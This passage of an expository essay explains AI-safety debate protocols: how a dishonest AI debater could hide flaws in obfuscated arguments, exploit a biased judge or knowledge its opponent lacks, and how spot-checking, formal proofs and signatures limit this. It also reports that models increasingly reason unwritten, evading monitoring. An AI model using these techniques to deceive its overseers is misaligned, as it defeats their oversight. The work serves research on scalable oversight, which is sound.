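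E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

*Soundness* concerns every possible Alice. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as we like. His size, counted in elementary steps that may each consult Alice's abilities, is at most a constant times

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η².

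To see how completeness works, suppose nine studies have tested a drug, and the claim is that most of them are sound and show that it works. In fact six do. With one level of splitting and ρ = 3, the opening reward is 1/9, the stake for the round about the studies is 1/3, and the stake for the judge's ruling is 1. Alice tells the truth, and Bob has several options:

| What Bob does | Opening | Studies | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
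|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Gives the claim 0%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gives the claim 0%, then invents doubts about the studies to match | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, Bob says that two of the six good studies are bad, but that he doesn't know which two. Each draw then leaves only four good studies, which agrees with his 0%. But he has to give each good study only a two-thirds chance of being sound. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it is sound, and she earns the missing third. By lying, Bob avoids losing the opening reward of 1/9 but loses 1/3 later. In longer debates the stakes keep growing, so he loses more in the round where he finally returns to the truth than he saved in all the earlier rounds.

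Against the right Bob, a dishonest Alice does worse than an honest one. If she answers correctly only 60% of the time, she averages at most 0.6/9 + η, or about 0.067, while an honest Alice averages 0.111. Under slightly stronger conditions, Alice therefore answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium, where ε is a margin we choose. For ε = 1%, she answers more than 95% correctly.

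Debate rules can give the judge a credence without a theory of logical uncertainty. The claim that "more than 95% of this system's answers are correct" is about a record, like a weather forecaster's 90%. It follows from the rules if training has reached the equilibrium and the conditions hold, even if the judge has seen only the path through the argument that the debate followed.

The conditions become demanding in deep debates. The equilibrium result requires Alice to know a stable argument on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 3, ε = 1% and one level, she may lack a stable argument on about one question in 900. With ten levels, this falls to about one in 18 million. An honest Alice then earns 1/177,147 per debate on the questions where she has a good argument, and a rare large loss on other questions could cancel this gain. Detecting differences that small also requires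 a very small η, and the bound on Bob's size grows as 1/η². These are upper limits from a proof, and real debaters may do better.

The number of subclaims in each split, q, affects Bob's size even more. He has to assign a probability to every pattern of answers, so his size includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims, about 134 million for nine and more than a billion for ten. Alice must therefore organise a large body of evidence as several levels of small splits.

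The protocol can still need far fewer training debates than the older kind of recursive debate. In the older kind, if Bob must guess which of nine subclaims is false at each of five levels, he catches a single hidden flaw about once in 59,000 debates, so he would almost never succeed during training. Under the protocol with ρ = 3, a useful training signal should appear in a number of debates proportional to 3⁵, or 243.

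### Stable arguments

In a *stable* argument, the conclusion does not turn on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. More exactly, suppose that we replace the true answers with random ones, each wrong with a probability of at most ε but otherwise related in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every such replacement,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

For the nine studies, ρ is 3. If two of the six good studies, chosen at random, turn out to be bad, each of the six has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, and the majority always changes. For larger bodies of evidence, ρ is about 4 when two-thirds of the evidence supports the claim.

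An argument whose q steps must all be right has ρ = q. This matches the bound in Adams and Levine's theorem, where the uncertainties of the premises add up. If every level is like this, ρ^d equals q^d, the size of the whole tree, and the protocol takes no less work than checking every leaf.

Suppose that Alice truthfully claims that a hundred steps are all correct, with the stakes still set for ρ = 3. Bob assigns the claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance for each. These probabilities are consistent with each other. When Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she earns only 0.01, whereas an honest Bob would have had to give her 0.11, so Bob now does better by lying. Setting ρ to 100 would make honesty his best choice again, but it would shrink Alice's reward for a true answer to 1/10,000.

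Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasise that the protocol is safe without stability, though it needs stability to be useful. The soundness bound also holds for unstable arguments, so a dishonest Alice can't escape it by making her argument fragile. When Alice knows the truth but has no stable argument for it, she loses the reward for a correct answer. Her average payoff shows whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she is often wrong or can't support her answers. This check requires a well-trained Bob, since a weak one might let a dishonest Alice earn as much as an honest one.

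One way to get stability is to gather independent evidence and take votes. The method comes from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten leaves, and for each leaf Alice has one piece of evidence with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 35%. If she has seven independent pieces for each leaf and goes with the majority, each vote is right about 99.7% of the time. All ten are then right about 97.3% of the time, which makes the conclusion more reliable than any single piece of evidence.

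To extend this to a deeper tree, Alice makes several copies of each sub-argument, gives each copy fresh evidence, and takes a vote among the copies at each level. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its leaves have enough independent support. Support is independent, roughly, if each piece of evidence is likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. The amount of evidence required grows quickly. With seven votes at each of five levels, every leaf needs 7⁵, or 16,807, independent pieces.

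If the pieces of evidence aren't independent, a majority vote may be less reliable than a single piece. Suppose each of seven witnesses is wrong 10% of the time, but whenever any are wrong, exactly four are. The majority is then wrong 17.5% of the time, so the judge would do better to ask a single witness. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent. Anyone who thinks two dam gates won't jam together faces the same question. Part of the problem the presumption of independence was meant to solve therefore returns when Alice tries to construct a stable argument.

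Alice must also know the answers to all her subclaims. Irving pointed out in a comment on the post that without this condition, a mathematical trick would supply unlimited evidence. A computation can be rewritten as a polynomial over a finite number system, so that a single error changes most of the polynomial's values. Each value is then evidence about the whole computation. But no realistic Alice could compute all those values, so the stable argument would exist only in theory.

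Barnes described the original stability requirement as fairly strong. In the version she discussed, errors had to shrink on the way up the tree, so that 90% confidence in every subclaim might justify 95% in the conclusion. The definition with ρ lets errors grow, in exchange for smaller rewards at the start. She also stressed that an argument has to be compact, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about who is lying. Requiring machine-checked proofs might handle mathematical subclaims separately, leaving debate for evidence that is fuzzy but plentiful. How often true claims outside mathematics have stable arguments is an empirical question.

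### What Bob has to know

A reader commenting on the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. If Bob gives the same estimates as in the earlier example of a false claim with ten subclaims, Alice can pick the false subclaim, say that his 90% is too high, and earn 0.9 when the judge agrees. With the stakes from the drug example, that is about eight times the reward for an honest answer. Training would therefore reward her for exposing her own lie and teach her to give false answers with flaws that only she can find.

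The theorem excludes this by letting Bob use Alice's abilities at every step of his calculation, so if she can tell which subclaim is false, he can too. Irving replied to the reader that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics, for example because they are the same model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if the models are similar and Bob can see either her thoughts or her context. But he conceded that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, because she could then steer an argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. Any result like this theorem needs some condition of the form "B knows what A knows".

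The condition is weaker than the 2018 rules' requirement that Bob know where the flaw is. He may be completely ignorant of it if Alice is too. But the condition covers everything Alice could use when she chooses a subclaim, including knowledge that never appears in her written reasoning.

Recent models make that part harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In the technical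 report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

A model that can do so much reasoning without writing it down could also find an argument's weaknesses that way. Bob would then miss some of what Alice has worked out if he only read her written reasoning, so access to it no longer seems enough to satisfy Irving's condition. This is less of a problem if Bob is a copy of Alice, since he can do the same unwritten reasoning. But even a copy has to consider the right question, and training the two for opposite goals may gradually make them different models.

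### Averages and equilibria

The soundness bound applies to an average over questions. An Alice who is right 95% of the time may be wrong on the 5% that matter most, and the theorem doesn't identify them. The bound also holds only if the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. The protocol's designers accept that the judge won't always be able to tell who is right on a particular question, but they argue that a bound on the average is enough for training, because the payoffs still reward Alice for being right as often as she can.

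The guarantee also depends on who moves first. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to the strategy that does best once a follower has chosen the best reply to it. Alice is the leader in this game, and the theorem guarantees that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who stops her from profiting, but not that one Bob can stop all of them. Similarly, every move in rock-paper-scissors has a move that beats it, but this helps only a player who knows the other's move in advance.

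Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker guarantee than a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the opponent does, and note that training tends to be more stable when a dominant strategy exists. The recommended approach in prover-estimator debate is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has nearly found the best reply before she changes again. The designers also believed that a guarantee about averages was the best achievable. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, have since found a protocol for the same class of problems that works on every individual question and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

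Neither protocol can correct a judge whose rulings are biased. Charlie Steiner, another reader, imagined people who tend to reject claims that sound negative and accept claims that sound positive. Such a judge might accept that nine in ten patients survive an operation but reject that one in ten dies. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can steer the debate towards the wording she prefers. If Bob predicts the judge's rulings, his probabilities for the two statements contradict each other, and Alice is rewarded for the inconsistency. If he keeps his probabilities consistent, he loses when the judge rules.

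Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He separates two questions. The first is whether the full argument tree would give safe answers if people judged all of it, with whatever errors they make. The second is whether debate training reproduces the result of such a tree. The theorem addresses only the second. A theory of logical uncertainty wouldn't resolve the first either, since a judge can be biased about a claim that requires no deduction.

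### Whether the obfuscation problem is solved

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. She found the paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, asked her why. He suggested that even if she already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should significantly change the views of most people who had heard of the problem. He also wondered whether she objected that a Bob who is merely proved to exist might be too inefficient to matter in practice.

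Barnes answered that she had always thought of the obfuscated arguments problem as a completeness problem, and that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post with Christiano. In that post, they asked how to tell dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. They never denied that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

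The argument with a hundred true steps illustrates her point. If it is the only argument an honest Alice has, she earns almost nothing when Bob says that one of the steps must be wrong, and a liar whose argument does contain a wrong step earns just as little. The protocol stops rewarding the liar, but it can't identify the honest argument. The physics debaters whose long trees needed every step to hold would still have the same problem, unless they could find other arguments with more independent support. Barnes thinks it plausible that they could have found such arguments and that they were using the wrong tactics.

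Pfau is right that the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. A judge who ignores suspicious arguments has to decide which ones are suspicious. The new rules remove the need for this decision, because fragile arguments earn little by themselves and stable ones still earn a reward. This is real progress on training a system without rewarding deception. The rules do less to increase the number of true claims a debate can establish, since Barnes and Christiano already believed that debate could handle arguments that survive a few errors.

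Barnes wants a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would not know in the argument about the factors of RSA-2048, but they would in the proof about primality tests, because their mathematical concepts let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. A judge who could detect this difference could trust the proof without checking every step.

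*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had explored a rule that might do this. When Alice splits a problem into subproblems, Bob may challenge her to solve similar ones in which he has secretly planted the answer. In the factoring case, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which interval contains the smaller one. If she can't say, her confident claim that an interval contains no factor of the original number isn't based on real knowledge. The rule requires Bob to make problems with known answers that are similar enough to be a fair test, and the post gives examples where he can do this and others where he can't.

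## Sampling the steps that matter most, and a proved limit

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to produce probabilities that Alice cannot beat, and the proof doesn't show how to find them. In the protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob instead studies how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, works out which errors could overturn it, and picks a subclaim at random in a way that gives him a fair chance of hitting one of those errors. He doesn't have to estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

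### Picking a subclaim at random

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if all of them are true" or "the claim is true if most of them are true". The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. If the rule doesn't turn her labels into the answer she gave, she loses.
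3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the labels. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ set in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her label for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d rounds, the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice wins if the ruling matches her label, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

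Li and colleagues return to their AI agent doing social science. Suppose the agent relied on a statistical assumption that we would accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice labels 66 of them as meeting both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 meet them, so at least 17 of those 66 labels are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of finding a false label.

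If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false label would overturn the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would find it one time in 50, and Bob would have to check them all to be sure of finding it. With ρ set to 4, Alice loses immediately, even if she is telling the truth. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that we should distrust an argument that depends so heavily on single pieces of evidence when fuzzy human judgement has to settle each one. The defence is reasonable if judges make occasional mistakes, because a judge who is right 98% of the time would get all 50 papers right only 36% of the time.

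### Fractional block sensitivity

The sensitivity that Bob calculates is 1 divided by the best chance he can guarantee of picking a false label. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, when Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, and it rises to 50 when she says that only 50 do. If a claim requires n steps to all be right, there may be only one false step, so Bob can't guarantee better than a 1/n chance of picking it, and the sensitivity is n.

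The sensitivity depends on the labels as well as the rule. If Alice says a hundred-step argument fails because step 40 is wrong, her answer depends entirely on that one label. Bob picks step 40, and the sensitivity is 1.

Bob often does best by picking some subclaims with higher probability than others. Suppose that a drug works only if its manufacturing record is genuine and most of nine studies are sound. Alice says that the record is genuine and that six of the studies are sound. She can be wrong about the drug only if the record is fake or at least two of those six studies are unsound. If Bob chose evenly among these seven subclaims, he would pick the record only one time in seven. He does better by picking the record with probability 1/4 and each of the six studies with probability 1/8. If Alice is wrong about the drug, he then picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4, so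 the sensitivity is 4.

To define the measure for any rule, call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if reversing all of its labels together would reverse the conclusion. *Fractional block sensitivity* is the solution to a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B and

maximise Σ w_B, with every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it adding up to at most 1.

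Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*. In this one, each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ, and we

minimise Σ tᵢ, with every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights inside each sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

The two programs always have the same optimal value. For the drug, we can give a weight of 1 to the block containing only the record and to each of three separate pairs of studies, for a total of 4. In the dual, the record gets a weight of 1 and each of the six studies gets 1/2, which also adds up to 4. Bob divides these dual weights by their total to get his probabilities, 1/4 for the record and 1/8 for each study.

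We can think of the two programs as a game of hide-and-seek in which the dual gives Bob's search strategy and the first program gives a dishonest Alice's hiding strategy. If she picks one of the four blocks at random and makes its labels false, each subclaim is false at most a quarter of the time, so no search method can beat Bob's.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing blocks together and hitting all of them. Without fractional weights, only three separate blocks of 17 fit among 66 supporting papers, but Bob would have to read 50 papers to be sure of touching every possible block. With fractional weights, the answer to both problems is 3.9. If Bob only needs a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, he can read one paper instead of 50.

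The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. They note that it equals, up to a constant factor, randomized certificate complexity, which Scott Aaronson had introduced earlier. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines randomized certificate complexity as the smallest expected number of queries that a suitable randomized verifier makes. So complexity theorists had already studied how a checker should spot-check an untrusted proof, and Li and colleagues saw that the stability condition in prover-estimator debate was the same idea.

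### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose Alice's claim is false and her labels pass both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she labelled wrongly. Correcting every label in B would lead to the correct answer and so reverse her conclusion, which makes B a sensitive block. The dual weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

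Alice then has to defend a false label, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the debate has reached a false leaf with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ,

and the judge rules against her. If she failed one of the checks along the way, she had already lost.

This proof doesn't depend on what either debater knows. In prover-estimator debate, an Alice who knew where the flaw was could exploit a Bob who didn't, so Bob needed access to whatever she knew. Here, even if Alice knows exactly which labels are false, Bob's random choice still hits one of them at least 1/ρ of the time. This seems to be the protocol's greatest advantage if AI systems can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. The bound also holds for each question and for every strategy Alice might use, so Bob can follow one fixed procedure.

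The calculation may still be hard for Bob, because with 99 subclaims there are 2⁹⁹ sets of labels that Alice might have got wrong. For a majority vote, he can take a shortcut because all the supporting papers play the same role, but a complicated rule may offer no such shortcut.

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims and the tree is five levels deep, it has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. With ρ = 4, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a false claim. The chance of catching it is at least 63% after 1,024 runs and at least 99% after 4,714. In general, about ρᵈ log n runs are enough to make a miss very unlikely, where d is the depth of the tree and n is the length of the question. The judge makes one ruling per run.

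So few runs are enough because Alice can't hide a single false leaf in this tree. If 66 of 99 subclaims support the claim at every level, she needs at least 17 false labels to defend a false claim, at least 17 more to defend each of those, and so on. By the fifth level, at least 17⁵ leaves, or about 1.4 million, are false. When the majorities are narrower, she needs fewer lies and the cost rises quickly:

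| Alice's argument at every level | Fewest false labels that could overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 75 of 99 do | 26 | 2.9 | 200 |
| 66 of 99 do | 17 | 3.9 | 880 |
| 60 of 99 do | 11 | 5.5 | 4,800 |
| 55 of 99 do | 6 | 9.2 | 65,000 |
| 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | 310 million |
| 99 steps that must all be right | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

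For an argument of the last kind, the protocol costs as much as checking every leaf.

An honest Alice wins every run if she has a tree within the limit and can answer all of its subclaims, provided the judge never makes mistakes. Under those conditions, a single loss proves that she was wrong. Li and colleagues assume that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question, and they treat that answer as the truth. A real judge who rules wrongly at random once in a hundred rulings would make an honest Alice lose about ten of 1,024 runs, while a well-hidden lie might cause only one loss. If five judges ruled on each leaf and the majority decided, an honest Alice would lose only about one run in 100,000. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent.

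### What no checker can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, which the debaters and the judge can query but cannot inspect to see how it produces answers. Their proof makes catching Alice as easy as possible. Bob is honest and works with the judge as a single checker, which sees the whole tree of subclaims from the start and can question Alice without limit. The checker can also submit up to m leaves to human judgement, choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

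Suppose that Alice's claim is true and that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then some other set of answers at the leaves makes the claim false, and the checker's probability of accepting it changes by at most

m / ρᵈ.

A checker that wants to be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, five levels and 99% reliability, it needs at least 1,004 questions. The protocol uses 4,714 rulings, less than five times this minimum.

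The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a conjunction of 1,024 true leaves and a checker that asks about 100 of them. However the checker chooses, it asks about some leaf in at most 100 of every 1,024 attempts. If that leaf is made false and everything else stays the same, Alice can still send exactly the messages she would have sent if her claim were true. Until the checker asks about the false leaf, its information is the same in both cases, so it reaches the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Bob's honesty doesn't help, because he can't tell the two cases apart either.

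For other rules, a single false leaf may not change the conclusion, so we hide errors in a whole sensitive block. The weights w_B show that this is possible. If we draw blocks at random in proportion to their weights, each leaf turns up with a probability of at most 1 divided by the total weight, so at least one block gets no more than that share of the checks. In a deep tree, we choose a rarely checked block of subclaims at the top, then a rarely checked block beneath each of them, and so on. Multiplying the shares across levels gives ρᵈ. The limit also applies to a checker that turns the answers it gets into credences.

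The black-box assumption allows the proof to change the answers in one block without changing the others. Real questions are often related, so a judge who answers one differently would have to answer others differently too. Alice's argument that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a million intervals is an example. If each interval were a separate question to a black box, Bob would need to ask about a large share of them. But the questions are about arithmetic, and a test based on Fermat's little theorem proves that the number is composite without examining any interval. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could exploit the structure of human judgement in a similar way, since that would require something like reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough.

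The leaves must also be different questions. If all 99 steps of a conjunction were the same question, one ruling would settle them all. The bound also concerns only the worst case. It means that some false case would probably escape the checker, but it doesn't measure how often real AI systems would find one. A dishonest Alice who hides flaws in predictable places could be much easier to catch.

Another possible way past the limit is to exploit the limits on Alice's own abilities. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The challenge in which Bob plants a factor and asks Alice to find it is one such attempt, but it works only where Bob can make suitable test problems.

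### Human time and machine time

The lower bound is consistent with protocols that need very little from the judge, because it also counts Bob's own questions to human judgement. Li and colleagues point out that *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in 2024 for debaters with limited computing power, could reduce the number of rulings here to one. But its debaters would have to work through the whole tree, which takes about 9.5 billion steps in the example with 99 subclaims. In practice, an AI would probably answer most of Bob's questions with a learned model of the judge. People would then have to make very few rulings themselves, and the scarce resource would be Bob's computing time.

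*Debate is efficient with your time*, a February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, studies the human side separately and proves that the judge can't read much less than the paper's own construction requires. Suppose the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits can choose each one after seeing the last, so there is one possible place for the first reading, at most two for the second, at most four for the third and so on, or fewer than 2^ℓ in all. These places must include all n bits, so ℓ has to be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. A judge who chooses at random and may be wrong a third of the time saves at most three bits.

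Their construction needs three bits more than the logarithm of the number of elementary operations in the computation. Proving that even one efficiently solvable problem needs many more bits than the minimum would be very hard. A problem that needed log₂ n + 6 bits would also need a circuit of at least 8n logic gates, but the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

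Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power. The lower bound of Li and colleagues partly answers this for arguments that split recursively. The judge may need to read only a few bits, but if human judgement is a black box, someone has to search on the order of ρᵈ places to find them.

### Checking without an opponent

Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method rewrites the computation as polynomials and tests them at random points. It fails when the computation depends on answers from an outside judge, because most of those points don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

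Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a more general limit in 2025. For some computations that consult an outside source, *succinct* checking, in which the verifier uses far less time and far fewer outside questions than the computation, is impossible. The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that if a computation asks many unpredictable questions and its output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check all of the answers. This is the same problem as in the conjunctive argument. Every way around the result requires an extra assumption. Debate assumes that one of the two debaters is honest, which Chen and colleagues find worrying because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

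They show that a verifier doesn't need the opponent if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic code that makes later changes detectable. It then gives a short proof that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier opens the list at roughly 1/ε random places and puts those questions to the judge. If all the sampled answers are right, any errors in the rest of the list are probably too few to change the output.

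Robustness is closely related to low sensitivity. Li and colleagues note that a rule that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. But the verifier here samples all answers evenly, whereas Bob can concentrate on those that matter. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, choosing evenly among all 99 finds a false label at least 17 times in 99, or about one in six, compared with one in four for Bob. Chen and colleagues' method also requires a full description of the computation in advance. In the debate, Alice can decide how to split each subclaim when she gets to it, which suits research tasks that nobody could fully plan beforehand.

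Chen and colleagues prove a second result for outside sources whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. One question to the source is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point almost always exposes a false list of answers. Any database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert human judgement.

A third alternative is to have the outside source sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) is mainly about privacy. In one example, an employer needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights but shouldn't see the medical records that a physician used to decide. The paper proves that no protocol can keep such data secret for every computation that consults an outside source, even if the verifier may work for as long as the computation itself and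 a second debater is added.

The proof also compares two cases that differ in only one hidden place. A prover might claim that one row of a huge table of random bits is all zeros, with the number of that row as the secret. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as if some row were all zeros when it isn't, and the verifier can detect this only by looking at that row. A verifier who can't be fooled must therefore look there and learn the secret.

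Digital signatures remove this obstacle because they let the verifier confirm that an answer is genuine without repeating the question. The prover runs the whole computation, collects a signed answer to every question, and gives a short cryptographic proof that its record is complete and the signatures are valid. The verifier never queries the outside source and learns nothing about the private data. This works even for a conjunctive argument with one false step in a million, since the prover would have to forge a signature for that step.

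The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. The signer also has to answer every question in the computation. Chiesa and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware for signing when the source is a database or an AI model. A million signed answers may then be affordable, but if the source is a physician, somebody has to pay for a million medical judgements.

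## The view that only fully checked arguments deserve trust

A judge could refuse to estimate how likely unchecked steps are to be right, and accept an argument only if somebody is sure to find any flaw in it. Alice would then have to present her argument in a form that lets an opponent or a program check every step. This rule is less drastic than ignoring every argument the judge cannot check personally, because others can do the checking.

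Trusting only fully checked arguments suits work in which one bad passage can undo the rest. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gave himself enormous power by inserting a few key phrases, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't realise it. A judge who read a random tenth of such a law would miss any given phrase nine times in ten.

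Full checking also means that the judge doesn't have to guess how persuasive the prover is. If a prover can argue convincingly for 90% of false claims, a convincing argument is almost no evidence. Suppose instead that a checker accepts arguments for 95% of true claims and for one false claim in a million. If the judge initially gave a claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, the checker's acceptance raises that to about 99.9%. The judge still needs a credence, but it is mostly about whether the checker is reliable, and it hardly depends on whether the argument has ten steps or ten million.

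### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate protocol that works this way:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step needs human judgement, she writes down the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
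3. The judge reads only those entries and decides whether the step follows from them. If it doesn't, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's computing time grows in proportion to T log T, which is little more than the time needed to do the task alone. The number of questions for human judgement doesn't grow with T. A person rating a contract would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

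Obfuscation fails because each entry has to follow from Alice's earlier entries. If they all did, her final answer would be right, so a wrong answer means that at least one entry doesn't follow. Bob can find it without any insight into where the flaw might be, by doing the task himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from hers.

These rules would settle the dispute over whether RSA-2048 is prime. Alice now has to write out the divisions showing that an interval contains no factor, rather than just assert it, and there are far too many. Bob can write out his whole proof that the number is composite, which uses Fermat's little theorem and takes a few thousand multiplications, each followed by a division. Alice then has to name a wrong step, which she can't do because every step is correct.

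### The price of a complete transcript

Someone has to produce and check the whole argument, even if the judge reads only one line of it. The protocol covers the problems in the class MA, with human judgement added, so it stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that handling arguments too long to write out is an open problem.

An AI argument may have no version short enough for people to judge, even if any reasonable kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, as most computer scientists expect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that this applies to human judgement and AI reasoning, which are both computations, but points out that a polynomial slowdown can still make the transcript far too long. For example, a model may answer quickly by using a rule of thumb that it learned from its entire training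 dataset, while a justification that people could judge step by step might be as long as the dataset.

Human disagreement adds a second difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for it by having Alice state a probability for each step that needs judgement. In their example, a researcher wants to combine the studies of whether caffeine improves learning in college students, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

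The standard for "close enough" has to be strict because small errors add up in a conjunctive argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity to such errors with a number K, which plays a similar role to ρ in the later protocols. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. When 100 independent judgements all have to go the same way, K is close to 100.

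The number of ratings required in the paper's proof grows as K². Even for K = 1, the paper's constants imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, enough to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's prediction. A practical version could surely use far fewer. The dependence on K is harder to avoid, because K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves human judgement only when K is well below the square root of that number. Writing everything out therefore defeats obfuscation, but a conjunctive argument still takes a lot of human judgement to evaluate if its steps are matters of opinion.

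### A program that checks every line

An argument in a formal language doesn't need Bob. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its users maintain a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so it doesn't have to be good at finding flaws. It also doesn't accept a step for being very probably right, as most steps in an obfuscated argument are. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean keeps track of which results depend on it.

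The largest test of this view so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 140 years to read at one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

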